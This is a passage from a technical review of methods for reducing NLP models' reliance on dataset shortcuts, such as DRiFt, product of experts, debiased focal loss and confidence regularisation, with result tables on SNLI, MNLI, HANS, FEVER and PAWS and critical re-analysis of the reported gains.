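The second set of probabilities in this loss can also come from other sources. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, train two networks on random halves of the data and use each one's predictions on the half it has not seen. A network can memorise counterexamples in its own half, which would hide its dependence on the shortcut, but it cannot memorise those in the other half. On MNLI, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 67.9% to 74.6%, while average accuracy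 fell from 82.4% to 79.4%, with validation group labels available for choosing the final model.

### Three bias-only models and three main models

He et al. tested DRiFt on SNLI and MNLI with three bias-only models. The first is the hypothesis-only BERT classifier. The second is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order. The third uses handcrafted features: the words the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, how much the sentences overlap, whether "not" or "n't" appears, and how much the sentences differ in length.

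Of the three main models, Decomposable Attention (DA) compares the words of the two sentences without using their order. ESIM reads each sentence in both directions with a recurrent network, so it can use word order. Only BERT was pretrained as a language model. The table gives in-distribution accuracy in per cent, and the rows marked "bias-only model alone" show the accuracy of each shortcut classifier by itself.

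| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | DRiFt, hypothesis only | DRiFt, bag of words | DRiFt, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, bias-only model alone | – | 61.8 | 81.2 | 76.7 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.8 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| SNLI, ESIM | 88.0 | 86.3 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| SNLI, DA | 85.3 | 83.9 | 62.6 | 75.0 |
| MNLI, bias-only model alone | – | 52.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| MNLI, BERT | 84.5 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
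| MNLI, ESIM | 78.1 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| MNLI, DA | 72.2 | 68.6 | 56.3 | 58.8 |

BERT loses at most about six points, while DA loses more than 22 on SNLI when the bias-only model is a bag-of-words model. The gradient explains most of this difference. DA is close to a bag-of-words model, so the bias-only model already predicts most of what DA could learn, and the gradients for those patterns average to about zero. DA can learn little else. BERT can still lower the loss by learning grammar and the relations between phrases, which also helps it at test time on many of the pairs that word counts would have solved.

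ESIM loses even more than DA on SNLI, although it can represent word order. The bag-of-words model gets 81.2% of SNLI right, so much of the training signal has to come from the remaining fifth. This signal is evidently too weak for ESIM to learn some patterns that it can represent. BERT needs less of this signal because it starts with knowledge from pretraining.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from discarding valid information. A bag of words narrows down what a sentence could mean, even though it does not fix the meaning, as He and colleagues point out. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. A model should ignore the first kind, but even an ideal model needs the second. For both kinds, DRiFt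 removes the reward for what a feature predicts on its own and leaves a reward only for using it in combination with the rest of the input.

### The cheating-feature test

To control the strength of the shortcut, He and colleagues put a label and the word "and" in front of every SNLI hypothesis, for example "contradiction and". In the training data, this label was correct with a probability called the cheating rate, and random otherwise. In the test data, it was always random. The bias-only model was the hypothesis-only classifier, to simulate a case where researchers suspect a problem somewhere in the hypothesis but don't know what it is.

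With ordinary training, accuracy fell little at cheating rates up to about 0.6, but at 0.9 all three main models had lost about 20 points. With DRiFt, the largest loss was about five points. DRiFt started from a lower accuracy, however, because the hypothesis-only classifier captures useful information in addition to the prefix.

In the best case, the bias-only model predicts the correct label with certainty whenever the prefix leaks it, and gives every label equal probability whenever the prefix is random. The examples with leaked labels then have zero gradient and the others have the ordinary gradient, so DRiFt is equivalent to deleting the leaked examples. He et al. trained a model with those examples deleted, and it beat ordinary training at every cheating rate tested. Its accuracy still fell at high cheating rates because few examples remained. No real classifier could match this best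 case from the prefix alone, since the prefix "contradiction" looks the same whether it leaks the label or was chosen at random.

The worst case is a cheating rate of 1, where the bias-only model is right about every training example and the main model receives no gradient. Ordinary training also fails, because nothing in the data distinguishes the prefix from a valid reason for the label. Both methods perform at chance on the test set, and only new or altered data could help.

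Sanh and colleagues repeated the test with 20,000 MNLI examples and a small language model in place of the hypothesis-only classifier. Once the cheating rate reached 0.6, accuracy fell faster with ordinary training than with the product of experts. As the rate approached 1, the product's accuracy also fell because there were too few counterexamples.

### Word overlap

He and colleagues report an F1 score for each label on HANS. F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a label with the share of that label's pairs it finds. A model that always answers "entailment" gets an F1 of 66.7 on entailments and 0 on non-entailments. Each cell below gives the entailment score, then the non-entailment score, for BERT trained on MNLI. Half of the pairs for each rule are entailments, so the two scores determine the accuracy. The last column gives this implied accuracy, averaged over the three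 rules.

| Training of BERT | Any words from the premise | Contiguous sequence | Grammatical unit | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 | 52% |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 | 67% |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 | 65% |
| DRiFt, handcrafted | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 | 69% |
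| Deletion, hypothesis only | 67.2 / 46.0 | 65.2 / 36.6 | 75.5 / 72.2 | 63% |
| Deletion, bag of words | 5.4 / 66.4 | 8.5 / 64.2 | 34.8 / 65.3 | 51% |
| Deletion, handcrafted | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 | 51% |

DRiFt improves both of BERT's scores for every rule, so BERT is not simply answering "entailment" less often. The weaker main models, DA and ESIM, mostly exchanged errors on one label for errors on the other. With the handcrafted features, DA's F1 on non-entailments rises from below 1 to between 27 and 48, but its implied accuracy rises only from 50% to 52%, and ESIM's from 50% to 53%.

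BERT's gain of up to 17 points probably overestimates DRiFt's effect, because the two training runs differed in length. He and colleagues trained BERT for four passes through the data normally and for eight with DRiFt, which converges more slowly. A later paper co-authored by He, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), found that longer training can raise accuracy on HANS even without debiasing. When BERT-base was fine-tuned for up to 20 passes, its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, and the final model averaged 62.5% on HANS. Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored almost the same, and their product-of-experts model scored 67.9%. Against a baseline of about 62%, DRiFt's advantage would be three to seven points.

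The pattern across bias-only models also raises doubts. Handcrafted features work best on average, and He et al. attribute their strong results to the fact that they measure overlap. But for the broadest rule, the hypothesis-only model gives the best scores, although it never sees the premise and so cannot measure overlap. Longer training or chance could explain this. Chance is possible because HANS scores vary widely from run to run, and the table doesn't show the spread.

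Tu and colleagues also suggest why BERT benefits more than the other main models. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, more than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found. They then removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS, which did not happen when the same number of random examples was removed. Pretrained models therefore seem to need counterexamples to learn the right behaviour, but can generalise from a few. DRiFt increases the slopes on these counterexamples, which helps most when the main model can learn from a small number of them.

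### Stress tests

He et al. also used stress tests that append phrases to MNLI examples without changing the correct answer. Adding "false is not true" introduces a negation, and adding "true is true" reduces the share of overlapping words. A model that relies on negation or word overlap should then miss entailments.

Ordinary BERT does miss these entailments, with an F1 of 2.4 on the negation test and 19.2 on the overlap test. DRiFt raises the negation score to 7.3 with the hypothesis-only model, 17.9 with the bag of words and 4.3 with the handcrafted features. The corresponding overlap scores are 27.5, 18.3 and 15.0, so the last two are lower than with ordinary training. He et al. write that all debiased models improve on entailments, but this is not true of their overlap results for BERT, or for DA, where all three scores fall.

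The handcrafted features should have helped most, because they include both negation and overlap. One explanation is that the added phrases disturb the models in some other way. The handcrafted classifier loses little accuracy on these tests, which suggests that the tests do not isolate the shortcuts it uses. On a test with antonyms, BERT improved from 66.0 to about 75 or 76 with each bias-only model. That test contains only contradictions, so predicting that label more often in general would also raise the score. A test with sentences of altered length showed no consistent gain.

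### Deleting the examples that the bias-only model gets right

A simpler method is to delete every training example that the bias-only model classifies correctly and train on the rest. Gururangan et al. warned that this could create new shortcuts. He et al. tried it with all three bias-only models. With the bag-of-words model, accuracy on SNLI fell to 35.8% for BERT, 27.1% for DA and 22.2% for ESIM. DA and ESIM scored well below the 33% expected from guessing, so they had learned patterns that led them to wrong answers.

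In the worked example, the bias-only model gives 100 pairs an entailment probability of 0.90, and 90 of them are entailments. Deletion removes those 90 and leaves ten pairs that are not entailments. The shortcut now predicts "not entailment" perfectly, so the main model learns to over-correct. The product keeps the 90 pairs. At the start of training, their slopes on the entailment logit add up to 90 × (−0.10) = −9, which balances the +9 from the other ten. The HANS results fit this account because BERT predicts "non-entailment" for almost everything after deletion with the bag-of-words or handcrafted model. In the best case of the cheating-feature test, deletion works because the remaining prefixes are random instead of reversed.

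More careful forms of deletion do better. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) remove examples in small batches. In each round, they train simple classifiers on random parts of the remaining data, test them on the other parts, and remove the examples that the classifiers most often get right. If a shortcut starts to predict the opposite label, the next round's classifiers can detect that too. On SNLI, this left 182,000 of 550,000 examples. Training RoBERTa-large on these examples raised its accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 88.4% to 94.1% for the broadest rule, from 28.2% to 46.3% for contiguous sequences and from 21.7% to 38.5% for grammatical units. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%. The paper does not report accuracy on entailments, so some over-correction is possible.

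A stricter version of the filter kept 92,000 examples and also removed predictable examples from the evaluation data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter seems to remove some examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) combines deletion with the DRiFt loss, but uses the main model only to measure how hard each example is apart from the shortcut. The method keeps the examples that are hard for the bias-only model and fills the remaining places with a selection of the easy ones, so that the shortcut does not simply reverse. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose background predicts the type of bird, a network trained on 10% of the images reached 91.9% accuracy on its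 worst group, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on all the images. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. All the experiments use images, so it is unclear whether the selection would work as well for sentence pairs.

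## Training both models together and correcting several shortcuts at once

Clark et al. and He et al. finish training the bias-only model before they start training the main one. Karimi Mahabadi et al. train the two at the same time, with the bias-only model as a small extra branch of the main one. For the hypothesis-only shortcut, the branch is a shallow classifier that receives only the hypothesis, which the main model's own sentence encoder can encode. They remove the branch after training.

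Every training step uses two losses. The branch's cross-entropy loss, −log b_y, updates only the branch. A second loss, which combines the two models, updates the main model. The gradient of the branch's loss stops before it reaches any weights the two models share, because it would otherwise train the shared encoder to represent the shortcut more clearly.

An untrained branch gives the labels roughly equal probabilities, so the main model's first steps should be close to ordinary fine-tuning, and the correction should grow as the branch learns. The main benefit of training both together is convenience. On HANS, the jointly trained product scores 66.3%, similar to the 67.9% of Clark and colleagues' two-stage version.

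### Debiased focal loss

The combined loss can be the product's, or it can be a new one that Karimi Mahabadi et al. call debiased focal loss:

L = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

Here b_y and p_y are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give the correct label. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) explains that the original focal loss has 1 − p_y in place of 1 − b_y. The original loss trains a single model and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for that model, while the debiased version gives more weight to those that are hard for the bias-only model.

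The exponent γ sets how strongly the loss down-weights examples that the bias-only model predicts correctly. At γ = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and at γ = 1 it is the reweighting that Clark and colleagues used for comparison. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the example's weight is 0.1 at γ = 1 and 0.01 at γ = 2. If the probability is 0.05, the weight is 0.95 at γ = 1 and 0.90 at γ = 2.

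Scaling the loss and multiplying the probabilities can teach the main model different things. Take a group of examples that share a shortcut and have nothing else in common, and let q_k be the share of them with label k. Suppose the bias-only model has learned these shares exactly, so b_k = q_k. The main model minimises the product's loss on this group by giving every label the same probability. It minimises debiased focal loss with

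p_k ∝ q_k · (1 − q_k)^γ

If 90% of the group are entailments and the other two labels have 5% each, the main model learns to give entailment a probability of 0.49 at γ = 1 and 0.09 at γ = 2. A neutral model would give it 0.33, so γ = 1 leaves part of the shortcut in place and γ = 2 over-corrects. For a weaker shortcut, with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the probabilities are 0.43 and 0.27, and no single γ is neutral for shortcuts of every strength.

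Orgad and Belinkov (2022) later used the same loss and the same gradient block in *BLIND* to reduce gender and racial bias in text classifiers.

### Results for one shortcut at a time

Each table cell gives accuracy on the challenge set or hard subset, with in-distribution accuracy in brackets. InferSent is a recurrent network that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately before comparing them. The MNLI hard rows use development data from genres absent from the training set.

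| Test and main model | Ordinary training | Debiased focal loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, BERT | 56.5 (86.0) | 64.0 (83.1) | 66.3 (86.5) |
| SNLI hard, BERT | 80.5 (90.5) | 83.0 (89.6) | 82.2 (90.1) |
| SNLI hard, InferSent | 68.9 (84.2) | 73.1 (73.5) | 73.7 (80.4) |
| MNLI hard, BERT | 77.6 (84.5) | 78.9 (84.9) | 79.2 (84.9) |
| MNLI hard, InferSent | 56.5 (70.0) | 59.1 (61.1) | 59.1 (65.9) |
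| HANS, BERT | 61.9 (84.5) | 69.3 (84.0) | 66.3 (84.2) |

The FEVER result is the most convincing. A model that avoided the label suggested by the claim would score only 50% on FEVER-Symmetric, so a gain of almost ten points must come from better use of the evidence. The product's lead over focal loss is less certain, because it amounts to about 21 of the 956 pairs and the paper doesn't report how much scores on this test vary across runs.

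Over-correction can raise accuracy on the hard subsets, since they contain only examples on which a hypothesis-only classifier fails. About a third of the SNLI test set is hard, so accuracy on the remaining, easy examples can be calculated. With focal loss, BERT gains 2.5 points on the hard examples and loses nearly three on the easy ones. InferSent gains four points on the hard examples, but its accuracy on the easy ones falls from about 92% to 74%. With the product of experts, InferSent loses only about eight points on the easy examples.

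With BERT on MNLI, the product of experts slightly raised accuracy on hard examples without lowering overall accuracy. Accuracy on hard examples rose by 1.7 points on the development set and 1.1 points on the corresponding hidden test set, where overall accuracy stayed at 83.5%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also compare their InferSent results with earlier adversarial training, which tries to remove from the sentence encoder the information that lets a hypothesis-only classifier succeed. Two versions of that method scored 66.3% and 55.6% on SNLI hard, both below ordinary training. The researchers explain that the hypothesis also contains information the task requires, and the adversarial methods remove some of it along with the shortcut.

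For HANS, the branch uses features of word overlap and sentence structure, plus the similarity of the two sentences' BERT representations. The scores are averages of four runs. Ordinary BERT is right on 98% of entailments and 25% of non-entailments, compared with 96% and 37% for the product and 90% and 49% for focal loss. Clark and colleagues' product reached a similar overall score with 65% and 71%, so it moved much further away from answering "entailment". The smaller shift here also leaves more of the shortcut in place. On non-entailments whose hypothesis is a contiguous sequence from the premise, accuracy is only 15% with the product and 24% with focal loss.

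### Two shortcuts at once

A model can learn several shortcuts from the same dataset. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train a separate bias-only model for each one, because a single classifier with all the features could also learn relations between them. The joint product adds all the log-probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b¹ + … + log bᴶ)

Joint focal loss instead averages the bias-only models' predictions and uses the average to compute the weight.

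Multiplying and averaging the bias-only predictions give different results when the shortcuts overlap. Suppose two bias-only models rely on the same cue, and each correctly gives entailment a probability of 0.6 and the other two labels 0.2 each. Multiplying their predictions counts the cue twice and gives entailment 0.82, so the main model has to lower its probability for entailment to 0.14 to fit the data. Averaging leaves the prediction at 0.6, but it weakens a strong shortcut when the other model is uninformative. If one model gives the correct label 0.9 and the other gives it a third, the average is 0.62, and the example's weight at γ = 2 rises from 0.01 to 0.15.

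Karimi Mahabadi et al. tested both rules on BERT trained on MNLI, using the hypothesis-only model and the word-overlap model.

| Shortcut corrected | Method | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis only | Product | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Hypothesis only | Focal loss | 84.9 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| Word overlap | Product | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
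| Word overlap | Focal loss | 84.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| Both | Joint product | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Both | Joint focal loss | 84.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

Correcting only the hypothesis-only shortcut doesn't improve scores on HANS. They are slightly lower than with ordinary training, but by less than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.9. Correcting only word overlap barely changes accuracy on the hard subset. Correcting both together achieves most of the improvement on each test set, and the joint product scores higher on HANS than the product with the overlap model alone. Overall MNLI accuracy hardly changes.

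A second test of joint correction went much worse. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, also trained BERT on MNLI but added a third bias-only model, based on sentence length. BERT scored 63.8% on HANS after ordinary training and 71.0% after product training with the overlap model alone. Product training with all three bias-only models gave 61.5%, and weighting each example by the product of its three weights 1 − b_y gave only 54.6%. The length model is probably responsible for much of this drop, because correcting for length alone lowered the HANS score to 59.5% with the product and 56.9% with reweighting. That model predicts the correct label for only 41% of examples, six points more than always choosing the most frequent label, so even a weak bias-only model can lower accuracy on HANS.

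Liu and colleagues got their best HANS score, 72.5%, by training three models, each reweighted for a different shortcut, and combining their predictions at test time. This triples the compute needed to make a prediction, and combining several models often raises accuracy even without debiasing.

Correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on others. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Think Twice* for BERT on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, with seven shortcuts. For each shortcut, they split the test questions by whether the shortcut works and measured the accuracy gap between the two groups, after allowing for sampling error. In the cases where each method reduced its target shortcut most, the gaps for the other shortcuts grew by an average of 0.6 points with the learned mixin and 0.4 points with simple resampling of the training data.

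*UNMASK* instead gives one bias-only model all the shortcuts that its automatic search finds. In MNLI these include three kinds of word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. The best variant combines product of experts with weights that even out each feature's distribution across labels. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0% (standard deviation 4.4). The gain is large because the baseline was low, and the final score is no better than those of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. RoBERTa started from 74.5% and gained four points.

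The same approach seems to have over-corrected on a dataset for detecting toxic comments, where the shortcuts include mentions of identity groups. With *UNMASK*'s features, the product of experts raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 66.0%, but a simpler list of single words associated with toxicity raised it to 69.3%. For each of the eight identity groups, *UNMASK*'s features made the model more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the list did.

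### Transfer to other datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI, corrected the hypothesis-only shortcut, and tested the model on 12 other datasets. These include science questions, pairs that differ by one adjective, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and Quora Question Pairs with duplicates counted as entailments. Where a dataset has fewer labels than SNLI, they merged the model's labels to match.

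They expected no gain on the two MNLI test sets, which have much the same hypothesis-only shortcuts as SNLI, and accuracy there stayed level or fell by up to 0.8 points. Both methods beat ordinary training on all ten other datasets, by an average of 1.2 points for focal loss and 1.1 for the product. The product's largest gain was on SciTail, the science questions, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%.

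These gains depend on tuning. Karimi Mahabadi et al. argue that target datasets need different amounts of correction because they contain different amounts of the shortcut. For each target, they used the development set to choose γ, or a similar strength parameter for the product, from seven values. Ordinary training has no such parameter, so the debiased models had seven chances to fit each target and the baseline had one. Selection alone could produce part of a one-point gain, although the losses on MNLI show that it does not guarantee one.

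Which datasets improve also depends on the main model. InferSent improved on most of the datasets, but the product of experts lowered its accuracy by about a point on SciTail, where BERT had gained most.

Results are weaker without this tuning. Liu and colleagues used reweighting and product methods that have no strength parameter. They trained BERT on MNLI and averaged its scores on four general tests, including SciTail. The average was 58.0 with ordinary training and between 56.6 and 57.9 with any single shortcut corrected. The joint product lowered it to 55.9.

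Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) raised the same objection about tuning in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, and tested joint focal loss on question-answering datasets not used for training or tuning. They trained BERT on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and corrected four shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from the question word alone. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 0.7 points in-distribution and by an average of 0.4 points across six unseen datasets.

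Their own method reduces an example's weight only if all four bias-only models answer it correctly. This keeps more of the training data, since at least one of the models solves 65% of Natural Questions but all four solve only 23%. The method raised the average score on unseen datasets by 1.7 points, but it also trains the main model on the probabilities of an ordinary "teacher" model instead of on the labels alone. Removing the teacher lowered the average by almost two points, which cancels the gain.

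### What agreement with the bias-only model can show

To check whether their models had become less like the bias-only model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues correlated each model's losses with the bias-only model's across examples. Both methods lowered the correlation. The product of experts lowered it more on MNLI and focal loss more on HANS, and in each case the method with lower correlation also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

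Mathew uses a simpler measure called agreement, the share of test examples on which the main model and the bias-only model give the same label. Both models are ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters each. Weighting examples by the hypothesis-only model's confidence, with the exponent λ set to 1.5, lowered agreement from 49.9% to 45.0%, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%.

A model that answered everything correctly would agree with the bias-only model whenever the bias-only model was right, so the ideal level of agreement equals the bias-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives that accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. The higher figure cannot belong to this comparison, because if one model is right on 57.7% of examples and the other on 89.1%, both are right on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement. With the lower figure, the weighted model's agreement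 is close to the ideal.

The reported accuracy and agreement don't show whether the weighted model improved on examples where the shortcut fails. Two models agree whenever they give the same label, even if it is wrong. The weighted model may therefore miss almost the same examples as before but give a different wrong label on some of them, in which case it would have gained nothing. The same figures also fit a model that newly solves 4.6% of the test set, all where the shortcut fails, and newly misses 4.8%, all where the shortcut works.

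Accuracy on a hard subset would distinguish them, but Mathew tested on neither a hard subset nor HANS. The closest test used 150 SNLI pairs with negation and high word overlap, on which accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six pairs. Some of the paper's other numbers are unreliable. The paper lists example weights of 2.74 and 0.27 for confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, a ratio of about ten, but its formula gives 3.7. The comparison of different values of λ is a simulation.

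Even a direct measure of reliance on a shortcut does not predict accuracy on other datasets. Of the debiasing methods Mikula et al. tested, the learned mixin reduced reliance most on average, but it lowered the F1 score on three other question-answering datasets by an average of 5.3 points. Another method makes the model less confident on biased examples. When it targeted the distance between question words and the answer, it raised F1 on those datasets by 2.8 points, even though reliance on that shortcut increased. This is likely because a shortcut learned from one dataset can still give right answers on another. Models that Mikula et al. trained on the other datasets often relied on the same shortcuts about as much as a model trained on SQuAD did.

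## Softening the targets on biased examples instead of down-weighting them

Training with the product of experts often lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced most of this loss to examples the bias-only model already solves. They took a BERT model trained this way to reduce reliance on word overlap and added the bias-only model back at test time. Accuracy on MNLI returned to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on HANS fell back to its original poor level. The main model had apparently learned too little from the down-weighted pairs to classify them on its own.

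Confidence regularisation keeps every example at full weight and changes the label the model trains on. An ordinary label assigns probability 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the others. If a shortcut could solve the example, confidence regularisation replaces this label with probabilities that favour the correct answer only slightly.

### How the method computes its targets

The method builds on knowledge distillation, in which one model, the teacher, outputs probabilities and another model learns to reproduce them. Here the teacher is a BERT model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and the main model is a new copy of the same architecture. A bias-only model, trained on the shortcut features as in the product method, gives each example a weight β, the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the teacher gives label k the probability t_k, the softened target is

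s_k = t_k^(1−β) / (t_1^(1−β) + … + t_K^(1−β))

The main model, with probabilities p_k, then minimises the cross-entropy with these targets:

L = −(s_1·log p_1 + … + s_K·log p_K)

At β = 0 the teacher's probabilities are unchanged, and as β approaches 1 they become equal. Suppose the teacher gives entailment 0.95, neutral 0.04 and contradiction 0.01, and the bias-only model gives the correct label, entailment, a probability of 0.9, so β = 0.9. Raising the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β = 0.1 gives 0.995, 0.725 and 0.631, which become 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27 after renormalising. These targets keep the labels in the right order, but with little confidence. If β were 0.05, the target for entailment would be 0.94.

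Utama and colleagues argue that the main model therefore has enough incentive to learn from all the examples. The incentive on a strongly biased example is small, though. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − s_k, so for a main model that still gives all three labels equal probability, the slope on the entailment logit is −0.09, compared with −0.10 for the product. The methods differ more in how the main model must rank the labels to reach a low loss. The product's loss can be low even if the main model ranks the correct label last, because the bias-only model can raise that label's probability in the product. The confidence-regularisation loss is lowest only when the main model itself ranks the labels as the teacher does.

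The softened targets may leave part of a shortcut in place. Suppose again that a group of pairs shares only a shortcut, that 90% are entailments and 5% have each other label, and that a bias-only model has learned these shares. If the teacher gives every pair's correct label 0.95 and splits the rest evenly, the average target for entailment is 0.38, which is far below the 0.90 that ordinary training would teach but still slightly above the neutral value of 0.33. For a weaker shortcut, with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the average target is higher, at 0.43.

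These figures assume that the teacher has learned the correct labels of the counterexamples. The correct label affects the target only through β, so the method cannot correct the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher gives "entailment" a high probability on a counterexample, β is low, so the main model is trained on the wrong prediction almost unchanged. If this happened on every counterexample in the 90% group, the average target for entailment would rise from 0.38 to 0.47.

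The method has no strength parameter to tune, which is an advantage because challenge sets often come without development data. The learned mixin has such a parameter, the weight of its entropy penalty, which Utama and colleagues left at its default value.

### Results on inference and fact verification

Utama and colleagues trained BERT-base five times with each method, and for each shortcut every method used the same bias-only model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations where they reported them. The models in the HANS row were corrected for word overlap, and those in the other rows for cues in the hypothesis or claim. FEVER-Symmetric has two versions.

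| Test | Ordinary training | Learned mixin | Product | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| MNLI | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 0.2 |
| MNLI hard | 76.8 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| FEVER | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 86.4 ± 0.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 60.5 ± 0.4 |
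| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 64.9 ± 1.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

Confidence regularisation does best on word overlap, where it matches the product of experts' eight-point gain on HANS. It leaves MNLI accuracy at 84.3%, while the product lowers accuracy on the hidden MNLI test set by 1.6 points. The gain on HANS comes almost entirely from two of its three rules. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% when the hypothesis was a contiguous sequence of words from the premise and from 57.9% to 67.2% when it was a grammatical unit of the premise, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% when it was made up of any words from the premise. These scores combine entailments and non-entailments.

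On the hard subset of MNLI, confidence regularisation gains 1.5 points and product-of-experts gains three. Regularisation loses less accuracy elsewhere, but it still scores half a point below ordinary BERT on the hidden MNLI test set, at 84.1%. That comparison uses only one model per method, the most Utama et al. could submit.

No method is clearly best on FEVER's symmetric pairs. Schuster and colleagues' reweighting by phrase counts, which needs no teacher, scored 61.7% and 66.5% on the two versions of the symmetric set in the same experiments, and 85.5% on the ordinary data. Confidence regularisation's advantage here is mainly that it scores a point higher on the ordinary data.

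The accuracy loss on ordinary data that this method addresses also varies between implementations of the product. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' jointly trained version kept BERT's accuracy on FEVER and MNLI. They used different bias-only models and training settings, so multiplying probabilities does not necessarily cause a loss of two or three points.

Distillation alone accounts for about three of the eight points that the full method gains on HANS. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unscaled probabilities, without a bias-only model, HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. They also trained it on the ordinary labels, weighting each example by the scaled probability of its correct label, and accuracy reached 65.3%. Both variants slightly raised accuracy on MNLI. The full method reached 69.1% on HANS, well above either variant, so softening the targets according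 to the shortcut also contributes.

Confidence regularisation also improved calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. On MNLI, the average gap between the two fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points; with product-of-experts it was 7.7. On non-entailed HANS pairs that fit the contiguous-sequence rule, the debiased model was less confident, and its more confident answers were more often correct.

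### The trade-off on paraphrases

The method does much less on Quora Question Pairs and PAWS. Utama et al. report accuracy on duplicates and non-duplicates separately.

| Test | Ordinary training | Learned mixin | Product | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, duplicates | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 85.0 ± 0.7 |
| Quora, non-duplicates | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 91.5 ± 0.4 |
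| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 69.7 ± 4.3 | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 91.0 ± 1.8 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 51.7 ± 4.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 | 19.8 ± 1.3 |

Confidence regularisation doubles accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates, but only to about 20%. Product-of-experts reaches about 50% but loses 26 points on duplicates. Utama and colleagues describe their confidence regularisation result as a balance point, beyond which the model cannot gain accuracy on one label without losing it on the other.

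Averaged over the two labels, accuracy is 60.5% for the product, 55.4% for confidence regularisation and 53.4% for ordinary BERT. But a model can raise this average without getting better at telling duplicates from non-duplicates. Suppose a model gives each pair a score and labels it a duplicate if the score is above some threshold. Suppose also that the scores of duplicates and non-duplicates follow two bell curves of equal width. The two accuracies then determine the distance between the curves, which is 0.57 standard deviations for ordinary BERT, 0.56 for the learned mixin, 0.55 for the product and 0.49 for confidence regularisation. Under these assumptions, all three debiasing methods did little more than raise the threshold, and the product raised it further.

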